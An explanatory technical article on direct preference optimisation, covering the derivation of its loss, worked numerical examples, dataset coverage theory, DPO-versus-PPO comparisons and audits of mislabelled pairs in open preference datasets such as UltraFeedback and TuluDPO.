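# Preference-data quality in offline preference optimisation, and how reference-free methods such as CPO respond

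## Background: training a model on a fixed set of preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. Each comparison is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better than the other, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate scoring model on such comparisons and then optimise the language model against its scores. DPO skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on comparisons collected beforehand. The model produces no new responses during training, and the procedure has no step that detects errors in the dataset, so the model learns from them too.

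### Response probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

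The policy, written $\pi$, is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1 and its natural log-probability is −2.3. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens and have tiny probabilities, so all the losses use logarithms. Each extra token adds a number that is zero or negative, so a long response usually has a lower log-probability than a short one, however good it is. For example, a 200-token response that averages −0.2 per token has a log-probability of −40.

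Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over a set of example responses. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) presents the gradients of many training methods in one common form, in which SFT weights every token of every example equally, with a weight of one. The loss has no term for a worse response, so SFT cannot teach the model which of two plausible answers to avoid. Developers usually run SFT first and apply DPO to the result.

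### Where the labels come from

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. In the original form of RLHF, people read both responses and picked one. That is slow and expensive, and models now do much of the labelling. A reward model, trained on earlier comparisons to score responses, can rank new ones. A general-purpose language model can also judge responses, as in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. In *SP2DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used three language models to re-examine 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs. The models rated how large the difference between the responses was and how confident one could be in it. The paper assumed that the dataset mixes factual errors with matters of taste and some mislabelling.

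Developers can also build preference pairs without judging the responses. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, took the chosen response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion. They did this for 200,000 prompts without comparing the two answers to any of them. For the non-reasoning version, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), which studies DPO despite its title, counts 125,000 pairs made by the model-size rule, 125,000 judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The size rule is cheap and mostly right, but the small model must sometimes give the better answer, which the rule still rejects.

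### From preferences to the DPO loss

To learn from comparisons one needs some account of how they arise. RLHF and DPO both use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a numerical score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller picking $y_w$ over $y_l$ depends on the difference in scores:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

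Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Some disagreement is therefore part of the model. With a lead of 1, about 27% of labels should favour the lower-scoring response. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that there is often no way to check whether a given dataset fits the model.

RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons and then looks for the policy that maximises

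$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that training starts from, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence is zero when the policy equals the reference model and grows as the policy becomes less like it. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for responses like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce poor responses that the reward model scores highly. The number $\beta$ (beta) sets how strong the penalty is.

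The usual algorithm for this search is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). According to Wang and colleagues, PPO requires holding four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates future reward) and generating new responses at every gradient step. DPO avoids PPO by solving the maximisation analytically.

Fix one prompt and write the objective as a single sum, $\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\big(r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\big)$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns maximising this into minimising

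$$\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting it, the sum to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy: the reference model with the probability of each response multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the whole rescaled.

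As it stands this is no use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model only ever needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels. What remains is the probability of a label in terms of $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ alone. The last step is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and to choose its parameters so that the observed labels are as probable as possible. For one pair the loss is

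$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

with the policy margin $m_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ and the reference margin $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ built in the same way from the reference model. The loss for a dataset is the average over its pairs. No separate reward model is left. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ does its job, and later methods that drop the reference model change exactly this quantity.

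### One pair, with numbers

Take beta = 0.1, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and suppose that partway through training the log-probabilities for one pair are these (the numbers are invented):

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −42.0 | −40.0 | −2.0 |
| Policy | −41.0 | −44.0 | 3.0 |

The policy margin exceeds the reference margin by 5. Multiplying by beta gives 0.5, and $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.622, so the loss is $-\log 0.622=0.474$. At the first training step, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the difference between the margins is zero and the loss is $\log 2=0.693$ for every pair in any dataset. If the labeller had marked this pair the wrong way round, the same log-probabilities would give a loss of 0.974, and the gradient would push the policy towards the worse response.

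The example also shows what beta does. To bring the loss on this pair down to 0.1, the difference in margins would have to reach 22.5, which means the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one would have to be about six billion times what they were under the reference model. At beta = 1, a difference of 2.25 is enough, and the odds grow less than tenfold. A small beta therefore lets the policy move far from the reference model before the loss flattens out, while a large one keeps it close. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), which tuned a GPT-4.1 mini model through OpenAI's DPO service at betas from 2 down to 0.05, reports the reciprocal of beta for this reason, so that a higher number means stronger pressure from the preferences.

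The derivation concerns where training ends up, and there a small beta means a weak anchor. He et al. write instead that smaller betas anchor the policy more tightly. This is partly right for single steps, because beta also multiplies the gradient of each pair, so a small beta makes early updates gentler. Betas from different recipes are not always comparable. An implementation that averages log-probabilities over tokens, rather than summing them as in the formula above, gets margins that can be hundreds of times smaller, so it needs a much larger beta to have the same effect.

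### Offline training and sampling from the policy

Preference data are "offline" if the responses are generated before training starts, and "on-policy" if they come from the model being trained or a recent copy of it. A dataset can be both. For example, a developer may sample responses from the SFT model, rank them with a reward model, and run ordinary DPO on the resulting pairs. The data are on-policy at the first step and become less so as the policy changes, but training remains offline throughout.

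PPO and related methods generate new responses throughout training. In each cycle, the current policy writes responses, a reward model or a checking program scores them, and training updates the parameters. Generating the responses takes most of the compute. In the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used roughly 5 times as much compute to generate responses as to train on them for the 32-billion-parameter model, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter one. Offline DPO requires no generation during training, although someone had to produce the responses in the dataset once beforehand.

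In exchange, the developer gets no feedback on mistakes that the policy starts to make during training. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, describes a compromise called online DPO. For each prompt, the current policy writes two responses, a reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one, and a version of the DPO loss weights the responses by those probabilities. Mistral's models tended to repeat themselves endlessly, so the procedure counts any looping response as the loser. A fixed dataset could penalise such loops only if it contained examples of them. Mistral found the online version significantly better than both SFT and offline DPO at matching human preferences. However, Pan and colleagues cite work in which relying heavily on on-policy data made training unstable and performance dropped.

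### DPO in recent training recipes

DPO is still in regular use, mostly as the second of three training stages. *WildTrace* (October 2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the key parts of a typical modern recipe, and Olmo 3 follows that order. Ettinger and colleagues tested what the DPO stage contributes to their 7-billion-parameter model. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the SFT model scored 70.1. Adding DPO alone raised this to 72.7 and adding reinforcement learning alone raised it to 71.9, while DPO followed by reinforcement learning gave the highest score, 74.1. These are single runs, so they are weak evidence that DPO alone is better than reinforcement learning alone. Ettinger and colleagues also note that most recent projects on reasoning models had left out preference tuning.

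AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (September 2026) describes a model trained in the same three stages, using 150,000 pairs from the Olmo 3 preference data, so a systematic fault in those pairs can now affect two families of models. Its results also suggest that the data is not always to blame when DPO works poorly. Instella is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its 64 specialised subnetworks. At first, DPO left it less accurate than the SFT model. The developers suspected the mechanism that spreads tokens evenly over the subnetworks. With that mechanism on, DPO changed the first-choice subnetwork for 54% of tokens, compared with 5% when it was off. After the developers switched it off, DPO improved the responses and preserved the model's reasoning.

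### The chat benchmarks

Comparisons of preference losses often rest on two chat benchmarks, and in both of them a language model is the judge.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own. It then uses a regression to estimate the win rate if both sides had written equally long answers. The instructions are fairly simple and in English, and judges somewhat favour their own outputs. Length also still affects the score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's score ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

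In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from 500 difficult prompts that users had submitted to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. A judge model compares each new answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. It judges each pair in both orders, which deals with position bias, but answers can still gain an advantage from being longer, using certain styles or resembling the judge's own writing.

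Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between their benchmark and the votes on Chatbot Arena, measured across 38 models of very different quality. Papers on preference losses typically compare versions of one model that score within a few points of each other, so a stylistic habit can decide which ranks higher. Chatbot Arena's operators have also stressed the difference between an automated judge's verdicts and human votes. When critics reported a 112% gain from training on the site's data, the operators replied that the experiment had used Arena-Hard, which contains no human labels, and so was not evidence about scores on the site itself.

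## How the dataset decides what DPO learns

DPO changes a model only through the pairs in its dataset. The gradient of the loss gives the effect of one pair on one training step, and a theorem by Pan and colleagues gives the policy that a whole dataset produces if training runs to the end. Neither contains any measure of how good a response is, apart from the labels. The dataset also omits almost every response that a language model could give, and the loss does little to determine how probable those responses are after training.

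### The gradient of a single pair

At each step, training moves the model's parameters $\theta$ against the gradient of the loss. For one pair the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\omega\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],\qquad \omega=\sigma\big(-\beta(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

The bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, although the chosen response can still lose probability, as the section on behaviour cloning explains. The pair weight $\omega$ is 0.5 for every pair at the first step. It falls towards 0 as the policy margin grows past the reference margin, and rises towards 1 as the policy margin drops below it.

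*Direct Preference Optimization* describes the weight as a measure of how incorrectly the model orders the two responses. "Incorrectly" here means "against the label", because the formula doesn't depend on which response is really better. The pair from the previous section, where beta was 0.1 and the policy margin exceeded the reference margin by 5, has a weight of 0.378. With the label reversed, its weight would be 0.622. So if the policy has learned from other pairs to prefer the better response, a wrong label gives the pair more weight than the right label would. The weight also starts at 0.5 whether the two responses are nearly equal or one is plainly useless.

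Several labels on the same two responses can correct each other. If 100 people compare responses A and B, 75 of them might prefer A. Let $z$ be beta times the difference in margins, A's minus B's. The two groups of labels push $z$ in opposite directions, and the pushes cancel when $0.75\,\sigma(-z)=0.25\,\sigma(z)$, which gives $\sigma(z)=0.75$. Training settles where the implied probability of preferring A matches the share of people who preferred it. Most datasets, however, have one pair per prompt and one label per pair. No other label on that prompt counteracts the first, so the loss keeps falling as $z$ grows and never reaches a minimum. In practice, the policy stops changing because training stops. Pan and colleagues, for example, made two passes over their data at a very low learning rate.

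### The policy at the minimum of the loss

Pan and colleagues also worked out which policy minimises the DPO loss, without assuming that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Let $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ be the share of pairs for prompt $x$ in which $y$ is the chosen response, and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ the share in which it is the rejected one. Their result is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

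The theorem assumes that the chosen and rejected responses in a pair are independent draws from $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. With that assumption the result follows from the same balancing of pushes as in the vote. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the pair with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected has frequency $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse pair has frequency $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The pushes cancel when

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}-\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\right]=\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

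and the formula satisfies this for all $a$ and $b$ at once.

Now take a prompt with three possible responses, to which the reference model gives equal probability:

| Response | Share of chosen | Share of rejected | Ratio | Optimum at beta = 1 | Optimum at beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.89 | over 0.9999999999 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.09 | about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.02 | about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

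At beta = 1, the optimal policy still produces B about one time in eleven. At beta = 0.1, the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power, so the policy almost never produces B, even though B makes up a fifth of the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues used 0.1 in their experiments and cite 0.03 to 0.1 as a common range.

The same power magnifies slight biases in the labelling. Suppose the reference model writes long and short answers equally often, and that 55% of the chosen responses and 45% of the rejected ones are long. A person reading through the dataset would probably not notice this difference. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, the optimal policy writes long answers 60% of the time at beta = 1 and 98% of the time at beta = 0.1.

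The ratio also depends on how responses are paired. A mediocre response that is always paired with terrible ones gets a high ratio, while an excellent response paired with equally good ones gets a ratio near 1. Pan and colleagues prove a related result for single training steps: a response gains probability if the dataset prefers it over its paired responses more often than the current policy predicts. They conclude from the formula that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and their experiments, described in the section on pairing, support this. For example, if beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel and the optimal policy is exactly the distribution of the chosen responses.

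The independence assumption can make the formula's probabilities wrong. In the earlier 75-to-25 vote, with A and B as the only responses, a uniform reference and beta = 1, A makes up 0.75 of the chosen responses and 0.25 of the rejected ones, so the formula gives A odds of 9 to 1 over B. The loss is lowest at 3 to 1. The formula overshoots because independence would require some pairs with A on both sides, and there are none. Real datasets break the assumption in similar ways, since the label depends on both responses in the pair. The formula is therefore a good guide to the direction in which a dataset pulls the model, but not to the exact probabilities. It also fails for the usual dataset with one pair per prompt, where the chosen response has a rejected share of zero and the ratio is infinite.

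### Responses missing from the dataset

If a fourth response, D, appears in no pair, its ratio is 0/0 and the formula has no value for it. The loss contains only differences between responses that appear in pairs. If beta = 1 and the reference model gives each of the four responses a probability of 0.25, a policy can therefore give D any probability below 1, split the rest between A, B and C in the proportions 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02, and have the same loss every time. The loss doesn't reward the policy for making D likely if D is the best answer, or penalise it for doing so if D is gibberish. This is the problem of coverage, the extent to which the dataset contains the kinds of response that one wants from the model.

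Pan and colleagues make a stronger claim about responses absent from the data. In another theorem, they state that a gradient step leaves the probability of such a response unchanged, and they conclude that DPO cannot promote good behaviour that the data lack. Their proof updates the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of each response separately, as if it could change independently of the others. In a real model, the probabilities must add up to one and all responses share the same parameters, and either fact is enough for a gradient step to change the probability of an absent response.

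The effect of normalisation can be isolated in a model with one adjustable score per response, where each probability is the exponential of the score divided by the sum of all the exponentials. A step on the pair "A over C" leaves D's score unchanged. If all four responses start at 0.25, raising A's score by 1 and lowering C's by 1 increases the sum, and D falls to 0.20. If A starts at 0.1, C at 0.5 and the others at 0.2, the same step reduces the sum, and D rises to 0.23. In both cases the probability of B, which is also absent from the pair, changes by the same factor as D's. Normalisation therefore cannot raise the probability of a good absent response relative to a bad one, and to that extent the conclusion of Pan and colleagues holds.

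Shared parameters can favour one response absent from the data over another. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a model with two parameters, in which three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). A response's score is the sum of its features weighted by the parameters. Suppose the data contain only one pair, in which the middle response is chosen and the last is rejected. The gradient step raises the first parameter and lowers the second. If the responses start with equal probabilities, changing each parameter by 1 gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first response, which is absent from the data, has doubled in probability, while the chosen response has fallen from 0.33 to 0.24.

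This is desirable if the first feature stands for something good, such as checking a calculation, and the absent response has more of it. Song and colleagues argue that DPO can improve on its own dataset in this way. The arithmetic would be the same if the feature stood for a confident tone and the absent response were confident but wrong. A language model trained with DPO can therefore come to favour absent responses, good or bad, depending on what they have in common with the responses in the data, so the conclusion that DPO cannot promote them is too strong. The dataset needs pairs in which the features the model picks up on correlate with quality, even if it lacks the ideal answer to each prompt.

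Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, demonstrated the harmful case in a toy experiment with eight prompts, eight responses and small neural networks. After DPO on a dataset that covered only some of the prompt-response pairs, the probability of one uncovered, incorrect response rose from 0.11 to 0.23. They also constructed an extreme theoretical example in which the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third a probability of 0, and the data contain one pair, with the first response chosen over the second. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 respectively minimises the DPO loss. It cannot maximise the RLHF objective, because the KL penalty is infinite when a policy gives a response that the reference model never gives. The example does not show that DPO training would arrive at such a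 policy, and it relies on a reference probability of zero, whereas a language model gives every sequence some probability above zero.

Song and colleagues turned the same idea into a general condition called "global coverage". When the dataset comes from the reference model, this condition requires a number $C$ such that $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\le C$ for every policy and every response. They prove that the gap between the DPO policy and the best policy is then at most of the order of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of DPO's implicit reward on responses like those in the data. They also show that without global coverage, a policy can fit the data equally well and be arbitrarily bad. The two-stage method with a reward model and online sampling needs the ratio to be bounded only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference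 model.

For a language model, global coverage holds formally, but the constant $C$ is too large for the guarantee to be useful. A 200-token response with a log-probability of −40 already forces $C$ above $10^{17}$. The constant for online methods is never larger than the one for DPO, but Song and colleagues point out that it can also be exponentially large. The theorems are good evidence about which method depends more on coverage, but they do not predict how well either will perform on a given dataset.

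### Why sampling new responses helps

Suppose the policy has drifted partway through training and now gives D 30% of the time. No pair contains D, so the DPO loss stays the same. Under PPO, about 30 in every 100 new samples are now D, and the next update makes D less probable if the reward model scores it below average, or more probable if it scores it above average. The KL penalty is computed on the same samples and pulls D back towards its probability under the reference model.

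This correction depends on accurate scores. In ordinary RLHF the reward model learns from the same fixed pairs, so its score for D is also a guess. In the four-response example, beta is 1 and the rewards for A, B and C equal the logarithms of their ratios. If the reward model gives D a score of 0, the optimal RLHF policy produces D 11% of the time. If it overrates D with a score of 3, the policy produces D 72% of the time. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy RLHF can reach by optimising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, so DPO can produce all the same errors and some others.

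Part of the benefit comes without any new scores. Song and colleagues tested HyPO, a hybrid that applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh, unlabelled samples of the policy. Over three runs on a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the comparison summaries an average of 50.5% of the time, against 44.4% for DPO. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference model, with an average KL divergence of 49 against 69. Both methods used the same fixed dataset, so much of DPO's disadvantage on this task must have come from drift. HyPO still won less often than PPO had in earlier work on the same task.

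New labels help in a further way. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a procedure that alternates between sampling pairs from the current policy, labelling them, and running DPO on the new batch. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy lies closer to the target. Its samples then cover the target better, which makes the next batch more informative, and so on. They compare the number of labels needed to bring the policy's parameters within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target ones:

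$$n_{\mathrm{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $C$ measures how badly the starting model covers the target, and $R$ bounds how far away the target can be. With $C$ = 10,000, $R$ = 10 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, and ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, an offline learner needs about 100 million labels and the on-policy learner needs about a million. The offline figure is a worst case over possible starting models. It applies to any method that learns only from labelled samples of the starting model, so a better loss cannot lower it.

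Kim and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the score of each response is linear in fixed features and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If the labeller is biased, the procedure quickly converges to that bias. Both methods also need roughly $C$ labels before they learn anything useful, so a poor starting model hurts both. They also show that if half of each batch comes from a fixed set of responses, chosen in advance to spread evenly over the features, two rounds of training are enough and the dependence on $C$ disappears. However, their method for choosing that set requires optimising over all possible responses separately for every prompt, which is infeasible for a language model.

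### DPO and PPO on the same data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on the same data. Starting from Tülu 2, an SFT model with 13 billion parameters, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO on each of five preference datasets. The reward model for PPO was fitted to the same pairs that DPO used. The starting SFT model scored 56.8 overall, averaged across six benchmark categories, and 91.8 on safety.

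| Preference data | DPO, overall | PPO, overall | DPO, safety | PPO, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of dataset mattered much more. DPO's score varied by 6.3 points across these five, and by 9.5 points when Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets. Three of the 14 left the model worse than before. Changing only the labels made a difference as large as PPO's average lead. On UltraFeedback, DPO scored 60.3 when the labels came from a single overall rating of each response and 61.0 when they came from an average of ratings for separate qualities.

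PPO gained most in coding (2.9 points) and lost 2.5 points in truthfulness. It also gained 2.3 points in safety, but almost all of that came from the Chatbot Arena data. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers on that site tend to prefer more toxic answers. DPO on their votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3. With PPO it fell to 79.4, so an online method softened the fault in the labels but did not remove it. In a later test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DPO scored 64.1 and PPO 64.9, or 65.8 with a larger reward model. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the table of results is clear.)

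Xu and colleagues report much larger gaps. They took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had been through SFT on unrelated instructions and trained it on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful answers. The share of safe responses was 41.6% before preference training, 55.4% after DPO and 99.5% after PPO. An extra round of SFT on safe responses from the dataset brought the model's outputs closer to the pairs and raised DPO's result to 71.8%. They then used iterative DPO, in which the model generates new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO runs again. This reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, though PPO's answers were still clearly more helpful. These results fit the coverage explanation well, since DPO improved each time the data and the model's outputs came closer together.

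The difference was moderate on general dialogue, where GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the SFT model solved 15.2%, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2% and DPO none. Xu and colleagues observed that the DPO model often wrote meaningless code. However, the CodeContests comparison was uneven because PPO's reward came from running each new program on test cases, whereas DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset.

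PPO also needs careful tuning to get such results. Xu and colleagues found that a basic PPO configuration lowered a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate on introductory programming problems from 38.6% after SFT to 18.0%. Larger batches and two other changes raised it to 44.4%. A team that compares a well-tuned DPO with a basic PPO could easily reach the opposite conclusion.

More recent work mostly favours sampling from the policy, though often with the DPO loss. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, on-policy DPO did better than offline DPO and kept improving from round to round. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) partly defends offline training. It grants that online methods do better "at times", but points out that some arguments against DPO concern its particular loss and do not apply to other offline losses, such as the one it proposes. This is a fair reply to arguments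 about DPO's minimisers, but it does not answer the lower bound of Kim and colleagues, which holds for every loss.

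## Finding and handling wrong preference labels

The bounds and comparisons above take the labels as given, but real datasets contain label noise, meaning pairs that mark the worse response as chosen. Estimates of the noise rate vary widely. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects figures from earlier work, in which crowd workers got 19–37% of labels wrong on one benchmark and reward models got 21–37% wrong across several datasets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most annotation noise between 5% and 20%. The gap probably comes partly from how errors are defined, since counting every disagreement with a trusted label as an error includes pairs on which reasonable people differ.

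### An audit of five open datasets

A quick way to look for wrong labels is to score both responses in every pair with a reward model and flag the pairs whose rejected response scores higher. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this for five open datasets with FsfairX, a reward model based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They also used Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, to rate each prompt's difficulty and clarity and assign it to one of 12 task categories.

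| Dataset | Size | Origin of the labels | Order reversed, according to the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | Mixture of more than seven earlier datasets | 20–30% |
| UltraFeedback | About 60,000 pairs | GPT-4 ratings | About 25% |
| ORPO mix | 44,218 pairs | Mixture of earlier datasets | 20–30% |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Averaged human ratings | 20–30% |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | Bugs inserted into the rejected program | Lower than in the other four |

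Some of the disagreement comes from how the pairs were ordered. In some UltraFeedback pairs, both responses have the same score, so their order is arbitrary. HelpSteer2 contains human ratings of separate qualities, including verbosity, which Djuhera and colleagues averaged to order each pair. A different formula would have reversed some pairs.

The main weakness of the audit is that a reward model decides what counts as an error. When it disagrees with a label, either of them could be wrong. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, the reward model orders a share $a$ of pairs correctly, and the two make their mistakes independently. They then disagree on a share

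$$d=e\,a+(1-e)(1-a)$$

of the pairs. If $d$ is 25%, as for UltraFeedback, a reward model with 90% accuracy implies that 19% of the labels are wrong. One with 80% accuracy implies 8%, and one with 75% accuracy implies none. In the 80% case, only 27% of the flagged pairs are really mislabelled, so discarding all of them removes almost three correct pairs for each wrong one.

FsfairX was trained partly on UltraFeedback, so its mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent of that dataset's errors, and it may fail to flag some of them. Djuhera and colleagues compared it with a second reward model on TuluDPO and the ORPO mix and found similar distributions of score differences. The result is therefore less likely to be specific to one model, but reward models trained on similar data can share biases.

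Someone auditing their own dataset can get a better estimate by having people relabel a random sample of flagged pairs and another of unflagged ones. If the reward model flagged a quarter of the dataset, and 27 of 100 flagged pairs and 2 of 100 unflagged pairs are mislabelled, the noise rate is about 0.25 × 27% + 0.75 × 2%, or 8%. Several of the losses described below require the noise rate.

### UltraMix and the limits of a single filter

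Djuhera and colleagues used their annotations to build UltraMix, a smaller dataset drawn from all five. They kept pairs in which the prompt was well written and not very easy, and the chosen response scored above both the rejected one and a set minimum. After they removed duplicates, 170,000 pairs remained.

This version had lost too many examples of instruction following, and models trained on it did worse at coding and instruction following than models trained on TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues therefore put back 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 pairs from information-seeking and reasoning tasks whose prompts were of only average quality. The final dataset has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and 81% come from TuluDPO.

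The scores below are averages over 14 benchmarks for two models that had been through the same SFT.

| DPO training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| TuluDPO without the reversed pairs | 54.9 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix recipe, label-order filter only | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| UltraMix recipe, prompt-quality filter only | 53.3 | 58.2 |
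| UltraMix recipe without the label-order filter | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| UltraMix, first version (170,000 pairs) | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, final version (190,000 pairs) | 56.0 | 62.1 |

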